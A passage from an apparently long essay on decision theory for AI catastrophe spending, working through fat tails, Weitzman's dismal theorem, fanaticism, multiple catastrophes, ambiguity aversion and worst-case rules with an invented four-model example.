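With equal weights, large spending is best because it saves far more years under High than the 1.7 it loses under Backfire. If Low and Middle each keep a weight of 25 percent, large spending remains best unless Backfire is more than twice as likely as High. These totals are finite because the loss has an upper limit. Without one, even a remote possibility could outweigh everything else.

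Equal weights are not neutral, because they depend on how the advisers divided the possibilities into models. They put half of the total weight on a 10 percent danger only because two of the four models start there. If the advisers had combined High and Backfire into one model, or split Low into two, that share would have been different.

The other two rows are much closer. In the second, moderate spending beats doing nothing by less than three weeks of consumption. In the third, doing nothing is best by about two weeks. Moving 1.7 percentage points of weight from Low to High would make moderate spending the best choice there, and few governments could defend their weights that precisely.

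The result also depends on how well spending works. On Jones's baseline curve, moderate spending would remove about 3 percent of the danger instead of a fifth, and the danger above which it is worthwhile would rise from 0.42 percent to 2.5 percent. If the government used that curve for Low, Middle and High, left Backfire unchanged and weighted all four equally, doing nothing would have the smallest loss, at 6.33, compared with 6.44 for moderate spending and 6.64 for large spending.

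## Fat tails, tiny probabilities and several catastrophes at once

In the invented case, a catastrophe costs 120 years of consumption and never more, so the government can always calculate the expected loss. Without such a limit, that may be impossible. The economist Martin Weitzman showed this in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) and called his result the "dismal theorem." His example was global warming, but his list of other possible disasters includes "runaway computer systems."

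### How an expected loss becomes infinite

Suppose a disaster that costs 10 has a probability of 1 in 10, one that costs 100 has a probability of 1 in 100, and so on forever. The expected loss is

10/10 + 100/100 + 1,000/1,000 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …,

which grows without limit, even though the worst disasters are extremely unlikely. If the probabilities were instead 1 in 10, 1 in 1,000, 1 in 100,000 and so on, the terms would be 1, 0.1, 0.01 and so on, and the total would be only about 1.11.

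Statisticians say that a distribution has a fat tail if the probabilities of extreme outcomes shrink slowly, and a thin tail if they shrink at least exponentially fast. The familiar bell curve has a thin tail. Weitzman's argument is that people who start with a bell curve can end up with a fat tail just by admitting how little they know:

1. Future consumption is uncertain, and its logarithm follows a bell curve with average μ and spread *s*. An extra dollar is worth 1/*c*<sup>η</sup> to someone who consumes *c*, where η measures how much people dislike risk. If everyone knows *s*, the expected value of an extra dollar is exp(−ημ + η²*s*²/2), which is finite.
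2. Nobody knows *s*, so people have to estimate it from a limited number of observations.
3. The true spread may be larger than the estimate. Allowing for this turns the bell curve into a Student-t distribution, which has a fat tail.
4. As consumption approaches zero, the value of an extra dollar rises faster than the probability falls. Its expected value is therefore infinite.

Conte and Kelly (2021) note that in a bell curve, an outcome more than three spreads above the average has a probability of only 0.13 percent. In a Student-t distribution based on roughly ten observations, the probability is about 0.67 percent. At five spreads, it is about 1 in 3,700 in the Student-t distribution and 1 in 3.5 million in the bell curve. More observations make the tail thinner, but no finite number makes it thin enough to prevent the infinity.

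Taken literally, the result means people should give up almost everything they have now to secure a little more consumption in the future. Weitzman did not recommend this. He concluded that economists who leave extreme outcomes out of their calculations should have to explain why those outcomes don't matter.

### What happens when the loss has a limit

Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, gives a simpler example. Warming of *T* degrees Celsius reduces consumption from 1 to 1/(1 + *T*). With η equal to 2, an extra dollar is then worth (1 + *T*)². The probability that warming exceeds *T* is (1 + *T*)<sup>−4/3</sup>, which has a fat tail. The expected value of an extra dollar is

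∫<sub>0</sub><sup>∞</sup> (4/3)(1 + *T*)<sup>−7/3</sup> (1 + *T*)² d*T* = ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>∞</sup> (4/3)(1 + *T*)<sup>−1/3</sup> d*T* = ∞.

The integral is infinite whenever η is at least the exponent in the probability, which is 4/3 here. A thin-tailed distribution with about the same chance (roughly 10 percent) of warming above 4.5°C gives an expected value of 13.

Pindyck objects that an extra dollar can't be worth infinitely much, even to someone who is starving. He suggests a limit based on the value of a statistical life, or some multiple of it if future generations are also at stake. In his example, this means that the value of an extra dollar stops rising once warming reaches a certain level. The expected values are then:

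| Warming at which the value stops rising | Thin tail | Fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| 5°C | 10.4 | 7.9 |
| 10°C | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 20°C | 13.0 | 20.8 |
| 100°C | 13.0 | 63.1 |
| Never | 13.0 | Infinite |

Any limit removes the infinity. With a limit at 5°C, the thin-tailed distribution even gives a stronger reason to act than the fat-tailed one, because it makes moderate warming more likely. A fat tail alone therefore does not show that a government should spend more.

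But with a fat tail, the answer depends heavily on where the limit is. Weitzman had anticipated this, and his own model includes a limit based on the value people place on avoiding a catastrophe. If that value is λ times a person's consumption, and η is 2, the share of consumption worth giving up to remove a probability *q* of catastrophe is

λ*q*/(1 + λ*q*).

For a 0.5 percent danger, the share is 33 percent if λ is 100 and 83 percent if λ is 1,000. Weitzman thought a λ of 100 was about right for one person's life, but probably much too low for civilization.

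The same problem affects AI. Jones's model avoids the infinity because it treats extinction as a finite loss. But if that loss were 1,200 years of consumption instead of 120, the probability above which moderate spending is worthwhile would fall from 0.42 percent to 0.042 percent. Moderate spending would then be better than doing nothing even under Low.

### How fat the tails are

Weitzman's best-known critic was William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who built one of the first models of the costs of climate change. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he argues that the theorem needs two strong assumptions: that utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero, and that the tail is fat enough. He doubts both. Ice cores, for example, suggest that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by at most about 12°C, which would cut off the tail.

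In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), Weitzman replied that his main ideas do not depend on the specific mathematics he used. Even if temperature has an upper limit, nobody knows how much harm warming to that limit would do. Economists usually estimate the harm from small temperature changes and extend the same formula to large ones, but formulas that give similar estimates at 2°C can give enormously different ones at 10°C.

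Nordhaus also looked for fat tails in economic history. He examined how much output per person fell over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. For falls of more than about 15 percent, the tail's exponent was 4.2. He concluded that the tail was not fat enough, because with an exponent of 3 the theorem would require η to be at least 4, which is higher than most estimates.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. Nordhaus calculates the threshold for η by adding one to the exponent, but his exponents describe cumulative probabilities, as in Pindyck's example, so the threshold is the exponent itself. For falls of more than 70 percent, he found an exponent of only about 2.4. With that exponent, the expected value is finite if η is 2 but infinite if η is 3, and economists use both values. The falls also occurred in national disasters, when the rest of the world could still send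 help.

Nordhaus's most useful objection for a government is that an infinite expected loss does not show that spending would help. If the worst asteroids are too big to deflect, they will do the same damage whether or not people build defenses, so they shouldn't affect the decision to build them. Likewise, the worst AI outcomes are a reason to spend on safety only if the spending makes them less likely. In his later article, *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (Nordhaus, 2011), he found no universal rule for when cost-benefit analysis applies.

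In *Testing the Dismal Theorem*, Anthoff and Tol (2022) looked for fat tails in estimates of the social cost of carbon, the harm done by emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. They estimated a "tail index," the exponent that describes how quickly the probabilities of extreme values fall. If it is below 1, the average is infinite.

A 2021 working paper reports the results of running three climate models 100,000 times each with random inputs. DICE and PAGE had tail indexes well above 2, so their averages were finite. FUND's tail index was about 0.5 when it gave future people almost as much weight as present ones, and about 3.5 when it gave them much less. DICE treats damage as a share of income, whereas FUND subtracts damage from income and can leave people with nothing.

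Anthoff and Tol also examined 2,786 published estimates from 148 papers. The index was slightly above 1, but not by enough to rule out an infinite average. In the working paper, they concluded that they could not reject the theorem based on these estimates, and in the published article, they found "qualified support" for it.

The test shows that the problem can arise in a model that governments have used, not only in Weitzman's equations. It can't show how dangerous the climate is, because it measures the tails of models and published estimates. Anthoff and Tol also describe work suggesting that the theorem fails when a model lets people respond to the danger by cutting emissions or changing how much they save and invest.

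Weitzman worried less about asteroids than about climate change, because astronomers have a much better idea of how likely an impact is. AI is more like climate change in that the probability of a catastrophe is hard to estimate.

### When a tiny probability decides everything

Nordhaus also imagines that people could spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid that might destroy the world. If utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero, they should pay even if the chance of a collision is 1 in 10 billion, or far smaller. Philosophers call a decision rule "fanatical" if it lets a tiny probability of a vast loss outweigh everything else.

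There is a serious argument for accepting the rule, though most people see this as a reason to reject it. A 99 percent chance of a loss ten times as large seems worse than a certain loss, because the slightly lower probability hardly makes up for the much larger loss. Multiplying the probability by 0.99 and the loss by ten again seems to make things worse still. After 2,300 such steps, the probability is about 1 in 11 billion and the loss is unimaginably large. If every step made things worse, this remote danger is worse than the certain loss at the start.

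To avoid this conclusion, someone has to reject at least one of the steps, or deny that a series of changes for the worse must leave things worse overall. There are two popular ways to reject a step.

One option is to put a limit on how bad an outcome can be, so that utility is "bounded." The drawback is that near the limit, a loss ten times larger is not much worse. If the death of 1 billion people were close to the limit, a government would pay almost nothing to stop the number from rising to 8 billion.

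The 120-year figure does not have this drawback, because it counts every living person equally and is limited only by the number of people alive. The government would face the difficulty again if it also counted future generations, because the number of future people could be enormous.

Bounded utility does not always lead to less precaution. Bommier, Lanz and Zuber (2013), in *Models-as-Usual for Unusual Risks*, compared two ways for a planner to value the time before a climate collapse. The standard way adds up people's satisfaction and gives later years less weight. The alternative turns the total satisfaction, *S*, into

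(1 − e<sup>−ε*S*</sup>)/ε,

where a larger ε means more dislike of risk. This can never exceed 1/ε, so the planner cares most about avoiding an early collapse. Bommier and colleagues set up both versions to describe the same economy when policy cannot affect the danger. Once policy could affect it, switching to the bounded version had about the same effect as multiplying the yearly risk of collapse by 100.

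The other solution is to ignore probabilities below some threshold, such as 1 in a million. Weitzman criticized economists for doing this with extreme climate outcomes, because any threshold is arbitrary. The result also depends on how people divide up the danger. A 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophe over ten years is above the threshold, but the chance on any one day is about 1 in 365 million. A government that considered each day separately would ignore the whole danger.

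Small contributions have the same problem. On Jones's baseline curve, $1 trillion of safety spending lowers the probability of extinction by about 1 in 10,000, so a $1 million grant would lower it by roughly 1 in 10 billion. A government that ignored such small changes would reject every grant, even if the whole program were worthwhile.

Most published estimates of the danger from AI are too large for fanaticism to be a problem. The median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament gave 0.38 percent, and even in Low the probability is 0.1 percent, the same as the yearly chance of fire in the earlier insurance example. Climate scientists call anything up to 5 percent "extremely unlikely," but as Quiggin (2018) notes in *Why extremely unlikely climate events matter*, most risks that people insure against, including car crashes, are in that range.

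If the loss is limited to 120 years of consumption, removing a one-in-a-million danger is worth only about an hour of consumption, so tiny probabilities can't dominate the calculation. They could if the loss included so many future people that it was a million times larger, because removing the same danger would then be worth 120 years of consumption. A case for AI spending that relies on the lives of people now alive therefore avoids the objection about fanaticism, which a case based on vast numbers of future people has to answer.

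### Why several threats need one budget

Threats other than AI might also justify a large sacrifice. Pindyck points out that if there were 12 possible catastrophes, and people would give up 10 percent of GDP to avoid each one, the total would be 120 percent of GDP, which is more than they could pay.

The difficulty can arise with just two threats. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, consider disasters that destroy part of people's consumption but leave survivors, so they are smaller than extinction. In their simplest example, two disasters are certain to happen at a later date unless people prevent them. Each would halve consumption, and preventing each one costs 35 percent of consumption both now and later. Welfare is −(1/*c*<sub>now</sub> + 1/*c*<sub>later</sub>), so a number closer to zero is better:

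| Disasters prevented | Consumption now | Consumption later | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| One | 0.65 | 0.325 | **−4.62** |
| Both | 0.4225 | 0.4225 | −4.73 |

While both disasters threaten, people would give up as much as 40 percent of consumption to prevent either one. Preventing each one costs 35 percent, so each project passes a cost-benefit test. But once they have prevented one disaster, they expect to be less poor in the future, and preventing the other is worth only 33 percent. The second project then fails the test, so the best choice is to prevent just one, even though the two are identical.

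For disasters that can strike repeatedly, Martin and Pindyck derive a general rule. Let *w* be the largest share of consumption that people would give up to prevent a disaster, and τ the share that prevention actually costs. The benefit and the cost, measured in utility, are

*B* = (1 − *w*)<sup>1−η</sup> − 1 and *K* = (1 − τ)<sup>1−η</sup> − 1.

The best set of projects is the one with the largest value of

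(1 + *B*<sub>1</sub> + *B*<sub>2</sub> + …) / [(1 + *K*<sub>1</sub>)(1 + *K*<sub>2</sub>)…].

Because the benefits of preventing several disasters add while the costs multiply, people who are already going to prevent the first disaster should prevent the second only if its benefit-cost ratio, *B*<sub>2</sub>/*K*<sub>2</sub>, is greater than 1 + *B*<sub>1</sub>. Suppose η is 3, preventing the first disaster is worth 60 percent of consumption, and preventing the second is worth 20 percent but costs 10 percent. The second project's ratio is about 2.4, which is below the required 6.25, so the second disaster is not worth preventing.

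Tackling threats in order of seriousness can also give the wrong answer. Martin and Pindyck describe three threats where the first is the best choice if people can prevent only one, but the best plan overall is to prevent the other two and leave the first. Judging projects one at a time can mislead when there are many small ones too. If each costs 1.5 percent of consumption and is worth 2 percent, with η equal to 2, people should stop after about 17.

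A second threat has a modest effect on the options in the invented case. If η is 2 and a government already gives up 5 percent of consumption to reduce the danger from AI, giving up another 5 percent of what remains for a different threat hurts only about 5 percent more than the first sacrifice did. If it did this for 12 threats, including AI, the last sacrifice would hurt about 76 percent more than the first, and the government would give up 46 percent of consumption in total.

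In Martin and Pindyck's model, a second threat makes preventing the first more valuable, because survivors will be poorer and will need the extra consumption more. But if the second threat could kill everyone, it would make preventing the first less valuable, because the people saved might die anyway. For example, a 10 percent chance that something else kills everyone in the same decade would make preventing an AI catastrophe worth about a tenth less.

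Some projects reduce several dangers at once. Martin and Pindyck mention that measures against nuclear terrorism might also help prevent bioterrorism. The ability to contain a new disease quickly would help whether the disease was natural or designed with AI. A government would undervalue such a project if it counted only the reduction in the danger from AI, and would pay too much if it funded the project separately under each threat.

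## Ambiguity aversion and planning for the worst case

If a government gives High a weight of 1 percent, an expected-value calculation produces the same result whether that figure comes from centuries of records or from a guess. Many people think the difference should matter, and economists have developed decision rules that take it into account.

Ellsberg showed how people respond to ambiguity by asking them to choose between two urns, one with equal numbers of red and black balls and one with an unknown ratio. When drawing a red ball would win $100, most of the people he asked chose the urn with the known ratio. They chose it again when the prize was for a black ball. No single probability of drawing red from the unknown urn explains both choices. Someone who avoids that urn when betting on red seems to think that fewer than half of its balls are red, but avoiding it when betting on black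 suggests that they think fewer than half are black.

Economists call this preference for known odds **ambiguity aversion**. A minority chose the unknown urn both times, and Ellsberg thought their choices were just as reasonable.

His better-known example uses one urn with 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown ratio. People choose between bets that pay $100:

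| Winning color | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 |
| Black | Between 0 and 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | Between 1/3 and 1 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 |

Most people preferred red to black, but preferred "black or yellow" to "red or yellow." This breaks Savage's sure-thing principle, under which a choice between two bets should depend only on the cases where they pay different amounts. The second pair of bets is the first pair with yellow added to each, so anyone who prefers red to black should also prefer "red or yellow" to "black or yellow." Savage himself broke the principle when Ellsberg tested him.

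### Choosing by the worst hazard model

Maxmin, the rule that Lashkari suggests for Jones's model, is to choose the option whose worst expected result across a set of probability distributions is best. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave it a formal basis in 1989. In the urn with three colors, the worst chance of winning is 1/3 for red and zero for black, and it is 1/3 for "red or yellow" and 2/3 for "black or yellow." Maxmin therefore favors red over black and "black or yellow" over "red or yellow," which is what most people chose.

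As Heal and Millner (2015) explain in *Should climate policy account for ambiguity?*, Gilboa and Schmeidler derive the rule by replacing the sure-thing principle with the assumption that people like to hedge, so that a mixture of two equally good gambles is never worse than either one. Hedging is appealing because someone who bets $50 on red and $50 on black in the unknown urn is certain to win one of the two bets.

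In the invented case, a government that follows maxmin, and so plans for the worst, spends nothing on precautions. Backfire is the worst hazard model for spending, and the largest losses are 12.00 years of consumption with no spending, 12.58 with moderate spending and 13.70 with large spending. If the government leaves Backfire out, the worst model is High, and large spending is best, with a loss of 6.50, against 9.70 for moderate spending and 12.00 for none.

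Maxmin does not weight the models by probability, so Backfire determines the choice even if the advisers think it has a one-in-a-million chance of being right. The rule also doesn't protect against a danger that none of the models describes. Berger and Marinacci (2017), in *Model Uncertainty in Climate Change Economics*, call this problem "model misspecification" and distinguish it from not knowing which of the listed models is true.

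Bradley (2024), in *Catastrophe insurance decision making when the science is uncertain*, mentions a less extreme version of the rule that takes a weighted average of the best and worst expected results. It leads to the same choice here, because doing nothing has the smallest loss in its best case (0.12 under Low) as well as in its worst. Ellsberg proposed another version, which mixes the worst result with the result under a best estimate of the probabilities, giving the estimate more weight the more confidence one has in it. If the best estimate gives Low and Middle weights of 49 percent each and High and Backfire 1 percent each, the government should choose moderate spending if it puts more than about 92 percent of the weight on that estimate, and spend nothing otherwise.

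### The precautionary principle

Laws and treaties on health and the environment often appeal to the precautionary principle, an informal relative of maxmin. One of its many versions, the Wingspread Statement of 1998, calls for precautionary measures against threats of harm "even if some cause-and-effect relationships are not fully established scientifically." Both the principle and maxmin focus on what could go wrong and can be applied without knowing how likely it is, but only maxmin specifies which threats count and how much to spend on them.

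The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected that the principle can forbid every option, because precautions create dangers too. Keeping a new drug off the market protects patients from its side effects but may let others die of the disease it treats. In the invented case, the principle seems to rule out doing nothing because of High and spending because of Backfire. People usually avoid the contradiction by noticing only one of the dangers.

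One reply is to restrict the principle. Sunstein himself accepted a narrower version for catastrophes whose probabilities are unknown, provided that people also consider the costs and dangers of the precautions. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, drawing on John Rawls, would apply maxmin only when people have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees, and could face unacceptable outcomes under the other options. He also counts only realistic possibilities, so people cannot reject a precaution because of a far-fetched story about how it might go wrong.

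These limits answer Sunstein's objection in some cases, but they also make the principle less useful for setting an AI safety budget. Even if the government dismisses Backfire as unrealistic, large spending still leaves a 5 percent chance of catastrophe under High, so no option guarantees an acceptable outcome. Gardiner's version is better suited to deciding whether to build a dangerous system at all than to choosing between two budgets, as long as nobody else would build the system instead.

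### Giving the bad models more weight

Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed a less extreme rule in 2005, now known as the smooth model. The government gives each hazard model *m* a weight μ<sub>*m*</sub> and works out the expected utility *U*<sub>*m*</sub>(*a*) of each option under it. It then chooses the option with the highest value of

Σ<sub>*m*</sub> μ<sub>*m*</sub> φ(*U*<sub>*m*</sub>(*a*)).

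If φ is a straight line, the rule is the same as maximizing expected utility. If φ is concave, rising less and less steeply, a loss under one model counts for more than an equally large gain under another. The more sharply φ bends, the closer the rule comes to maxmin.

Heal and Millner show that a government using this rule makes small changes to its plans as if the weights were

μ̂<sub>*m*</sub> = μ<sub>*m*</sub> φ′(*U*<sub>*m*</sub>) / Σ<sub>*n*</sub> μ<sub>*n*</sub> φ′(*U*<sub>*n*</sub>).

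The slope φ′ is largest where expected utility is lowest, so weight shifts toward the models under which the government does worst. In the invented case, those models are High and Backfire.

Whether this makes the government spend more depends on what the money does under those models. Measure spending *x* in years of consumption, and let δ<sub>*m*</sub>(*x*) be the probability of catastrophe under model *m*. Since a catastrophe costs 120 years, a little more spending is worthwhile if

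120 × Σ<sub>*m*</sub> μ̂<sub>*m*</sub> × (−δ<sub>*m*</sub>′(*x*)) > 1.

The term −δ<sub>*m*</sub>′(*x*) is how much extra spending reduces the danger under model *m*. Moving weight toward the dangerous models raises the total only if spending removes more danger under them than under the others. Moderate spending cuts the probability by 0.02 percentage points under Low and by 2 points under High, so extra weight on High favors spending. Under Backfire, it raises the probability by 0.4 points, so extra weight on Backfire counts against spending.

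A simple way to apply the smooth model is to square each loss before averaging. With weights of 49, 49, 1 and 1 percent on Low, Middle, High and Backfire, the results are:

| | Average loss | Average squared loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.89 | 3.59 |
| Moderate | **0.84** | 3.09 |
| Large | 1.02 | **3.05** |

Squaring changes the best choice from moderate to large spending. For the comparison between these two options, it has the same effect as raising the weight on High from 1 percent to about 9 percent and the weight on Backfire from 1 percent to about 14 percent. Large spending is better even though Backfire gains more weight because, compared with moderate spending, it saves 3.2 years under High and loses only 1.1 years under Backfire.

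Measured in equivalent certain losses, large spending is better by only about five days of consumption. A stronger aversion to ambiguity widens this margin only at first. Cubing the losses still favors large spending, but raising them to the fourth power makes moderate spending best again, and from the fifteenth power onward spending nothing is best. As the exponent rises, the largest loss in the table, 13.70 years from large spending under Backfire, comes to outweigh all the others. A government therefore cannot tell from the strength of its aversion alone whether to spend more or less.

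### Why aversion to ambiguity can reduce prevention

In *The Effect of Ambiguity Aversion on Insurance and Self-protection*, Alary, Gollier and Treich (2012) found that ambiguity aversion raises individuals' demand for insurance and for self-insurance, which makes a loss smaller. Under some conditions, though, it lowers their demand for self-protection, which makes a loss less likely. These results assume that only the probability of the loss is ambiguous.

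An ambiguity-averse person acts like someone with more pessimistic beliefs. Pessimism makes insurance more attractive, because a payout seems more likely, but it can make prevention less attractive. Suppose a measure would cut the probability of a loss by one percentage point, whatever the true probability is. Pessimism does not change that reduction, but it makes paying for the measure more painful, because people who expect a loss also expect to be poorer and to miss the money more.

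In the case of a person who has wealth *w* and may lose *L*, the most they would pay per unit of reduced probability is

[u(*w*) − u(*w* − *L*)] / [*p̂* u′(*w* − *L*) + (1 − *p̂*) u′(*w*)],

where *p̂* is the pessimistic probability. A dollar matters more after the loss, so a higher *p̂* makes the bottom of the fraction larger. Someone who has $200,000, may lose half of it and gets the same satisfaction from each doubling of wealth would pay about $1,260 for a one-point cut if *p̂* is 10 percent. If *p̂* is 30 percent, they would pay only about $1,070.

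This reason for spending less does not apply to extinction, since there would be no survivors to need the money. It could apply to an AI disaster that left survivors much poorer.

*Ambiguity aversion and the propensities for self-insurance and self-protection* (Snow, 2011) reaches the opposite conclusion about prevention because it assumes that effort reduces the probability by the same proportion whichever probability is right. A measure that halves the danger removes 0.05 percentage points under Low and 5 points under High. It therefore helps most under the models to which an ambiguity-averse person gives extra weight, so that person puts more effort into prevention. The invented case fits Snow's assumption exactly if Backfire is left out.

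Timing matters as well. Berger (2014), in *The Impact of Ambiguity Prudence on Insurance and Prevention*, gives the example of a young person who exercises to reduce the chance of a heart attack in old age. The effort comes many years before the danger, so pessimism about the heart attack does not make the exercise any harder. It affects only the benefit. Berger also assumes "ambiguity prudence," meaning that people do not become more averse to ambiguity as their prospects improve. The results for such people are:

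| What effort does to the probability of a loss | Effort and loss at the same time | Effort comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts it by the same number of points under every model | Less effort | The same or more |
| Cuts it by the same proportion under every model | More effort | More effort |
| Makes the models disagree more | Less effort | No general answer |

Spending on AI safety also comes before the catastrophe, so Berger's timing fits it better. That timing weakens the case for large spending in the invented example. Squaring the whole loss includes the spending, at most half a year of consumption, in the ambiguous outcome, although the government knows what it will pay. Suppose it squares only the expected damage from a catastrophe, averages across the models, takes the square root and then adds the spending. The totals are 1.90 for doing nothing, 1.81 for moderate spending and 2.01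 for large spending, so moderate spending is still best. Squaring also doesn't meet Berger's condition, because the aversion it implies gets stronger as losses get smaller.

*The Effect of Ambiguity on Risk Management Choices* (2015) reports an experiment in which people behaved more like those in Alary and colleagues' model. When insurance was unavailable, they invested more in precaution if they knew the probability of a loss than if it was ambiguous. This is a reason to expect people to spend too little voluntarily on poorly understood dangers, but it does not show how much a government should spend.

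### The collapse of an ocean current

Climate economics offers a fuller test, with real experts and a model of the world economy. In *Managing Catastrophic Climate Risks under Model Uncertainty Aversion*, Berger, Emmerling and Tavoni studied the possible collapse of the Atlantic current that carries heat toward northern Europe. They assumed that a collapse would cost 20 percent of GDP in every later year, a disaster but far from extinction. The figure is largely illustrative, since it comes from the average size of past economic disasters and not from estimates of what a collapse would do.

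The probabilities came from interviews with 12 climate scientists that another team had published in 2007. The scientists estimated how likely different levels of warming by 2100 were to trigger a collapse. For 2°C, four of them put the probability at 5 percent or more. For 4°C, three gave at least 40 percent, and for 6°C, two gave 90 percent. Three others gave zero at every level of warming, and one did not answer.

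These answers fit the pattern in which ambiguity aversion favors prevention. The scientists disagreed much less about the danger at low warming than at high warming, so cutting emissions would reduce the danger most under the estimates of those who thought it greatest. Berger and colleagues measured the disagreement by the variance of the scientists' probabilities. They show that if cutting emissions reduces this variance, people with a constant degree of ambiguity aversion should cut more than they would under expected utility.

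To find out how much more, Berger and colleagues added the collapse to DICE, Nordhaus's model of the climate and the economy, and gave the experts equal weight. They varied two numbers, one for aversion to ordinary risk and one for aversion to not knowing which expert was right. When the two are equal, the planner follows expected utility. The extra cut in total emissions between 2010 and 2100, compared with DICE without a collapse, was:

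| Aversion to risk | Aversion to uncertainty between experts | Extra cut in emissions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 4 | 0 | 20.1% |
| 4 | 4 | 23% |
| 4 | 10 | 26.6% |

Going from 0 to 10 on the second scale, with risk aversion at 4, raises the cut from 20.1 to 26.6 percent. But a planner at 0 is less averse to disagreement among experts than to ordinary risk, so the increase from 20.1 to 23 percent only brings the planner back to expected utility. Ambiguity aversion itself accounts for the rest, from 23 to 26.6 percent. The cut depends much more on ordinary risk aversion and on whether the possibility of a collapse is included at all.

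The effect depends heavily on the size of the loss. With a loss of 10 percent of GDP instead of 20, going from 0 to 10 on the second scale had about a sixth as much effect on emissions. With a loss of 30 percent, it had more than twice as much. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that the strength of people's aversion is also hard to measure.

They conclude that deep uncertainty is no excuse for inaction on climate change. This follows from their data, in which no expert thought that cutting emissions would make a collapse more likely. To support a similar claim about AI, researchers would have to ask each expert for the probability of catastrophe at several levels of precaution and check whether the answers move closer together as precaution increases.

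### Whether ambiguity aversion is rational

Governments shouldn't necessarily be averse to ambiguity just because many people are. People's reactions to ambiguous dangers can be a poor guide to policy. *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* (2012) describes research in which multiplying an ambiguous probability of loss by 1,000 had almost no effect on what people would pay for insurance. The amount depended far more on how worried they were than on how likely they thought the loss was.

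The case against ambiguity aversion rests largely on how reasonable the sure-thing principle seems. Heal and Millner illustrate it with bets on a horse race. Suppose one bet sends you to Paris if horse A wins, another sends you to London, and both send you to Rome if it loses. If you prefer the first bet, you should still prefer it when the losing trip in both is to Los Angeles instead. Heal and Millner admit that this is hard to dispute, and they do not think that people who follow the principle with Ellsberg's urns are irrational.

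They object to what the principle implies when combined with Savage's other axioms. Together, the axioms require a person to assign a single probability to every event, however little anyone knows about it. For example, a person must put the chance that the American president six years from now will be a Democrat at a figure such as 62.4 percent, even with no reason to prefer it to 53.7 percent. Heal and Millner argue that we should judge axioms by such results as well as by how attractive they look on their own. They compare Savage's system to Euclid's geometry, which works well over short distances but not over the whole curved surface of the Earth.

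On this view, expected utility is suitable for private decisions and for public ones with small effects, but less so when many plausible models disagree, nobody can test them and the future of humanity is at stake. Acting as if we knew the probabilities would then be "at best bold, and at worst dishonest." AI catastrophe fits these conditions at least as well as climate change does, because climate models rest on physical laws that scientists have tested in other settings.

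This is a good argument for admitting that the probabilities are uncertain, but a weaker one for pessimism. A government could accept several sets of probabilities and still refuse to favor the worst. Truman Bewley's 1986 theory does roughly this, ranking one option above another only if it is better under every distribution in the set. The drawback is that the theory often gives no answer, even when 999 out of 1,000 distributions favor the same policy. In the invented case, it could not rank any of the three options above another.

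Gilboa and Schmeidler assume pessimism in their axiom about hedging. Heal and Millner reply that economists who use expected utility also choose an attitude to uncertainty when they choose a utility function. That is true, but aversion to ordinary risk has a familiar justification, because money does less good for people who already have plenty. It is harder to justify treating a one-point rise in the probability of extinction as worse when the danger is already high. A rise from 10 to 11 percent adds as many expected deaths as a rise from 1 to 2 percent, but squaring the expected deaths makes the first rise count as seven times as bad.

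A maxmin government may also fail to carry out its plans, because the worst-case model can change as the government learns more. Theorists can prevent this by restricting the set of probabilities, a restriction the smooth model does not need. Ambiguity aversion may still be rational, but these points suggest that a government should justify a pessimistic rule to its citizens as a choice about values, because the evidence cannot determine which rule to use.

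### How much confidence a decision needs

Insurers face a practical version of this problem. An insurer that covers hurricanes must hold enough money to pay claims after a disaster, so it chooses an acceptable probability of ruin and uses models to estimate how much money will keep the probability below that level. But Bradley notes that a 2007 review by a Florida commission used 972 models, while the standard record of hurricanes hitting the American Atlantic coast contains only about 300 storms, about a third of them major.

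If the insurer planned for the most pessimistic of these models, its policies could cost more than customers would pay. Averaging the models would ignore how much they disagree. Weighting them by past accuracy helps little, because there are so few large storms to test them against.

Bradley's main point is that a probability does not show how much evidence supports it. Someone might estimate a 30 percent chance of rain tomorrow from the usual number of rainy days, then consult good weather models and get 30 percent again. The second estimate deserves more confidence. An insurer should therefore charge more to cover earthquakes in Pakistan than hurricanes in Florida if its best estimates of the losses are the same but the hurricane estimate has much better evidence behind it.

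He therefore arranges probabilities in nested sets. The smallest set contains only the best-supported estimate, such as a 25 percent chance of a flood. A larger one might cover everything from 20 to 30 percent, which is less precise but deserves more confidence. Scientists should decide how the sets are arranged, and the insurer should decide how much confidence it needs. If κ is the highest acceptable probability of ruin and γ is the required level of confidence, the insurer holds the smallest amount *Z* for which

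*P*(losses > *Z*) ≤ κ for every *P* in π<sup>γ</sup>,

where π<sup>γ</sup> is the smallest set that deserves confidence γ. In one of Bradley's examples, an insurer that takes three models seriously has to hold about $10 million, while a less cautious company that relies on one of them needs only $8 million. The first company can save money by passing some of its risk to the second. Humanity has nobody to whom it could pass the risk of extinction.

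Bradley argues that a decision with higher stakes should require more confidence, and so a larger set. A government could apply this idea by starting with the hazard model it trusts most, adding the others in order and using maxmin at each stage:

| Hazard models in the set | Best option by maxmin |
|---|---|
| Low | Nothing |
| Low and Middle | Moderate |
| Low, Middle and High | Large |
| All four | Nothing |

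A larger set of models never reduces the money an insurer must hold, but it first raises this government's spending and then eliminates it. If Backfire had better evidence than High and entered the set earlier, large spending would never be the best option. Extinction has the highest stakes, so Bradley's approach would push the government toward the largest set, where the decision depends on the model its advisers trust least. Evidence about whether precautions could backfire might therefore be more useful to the government than another estimate of the danger.

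## Minimax regret: limiting how wrong a choice can be

In the invented case, a government that follows maxmin spends nothing because of Backfire. If High is right, it loses five and a half years of consumption that large spending would have saved. In 1951 Leonard Savage proposed a rule that takes such losses into account. For each option, the government works out how much worse off it could be than if it had known the right hazard model and made the best choice.

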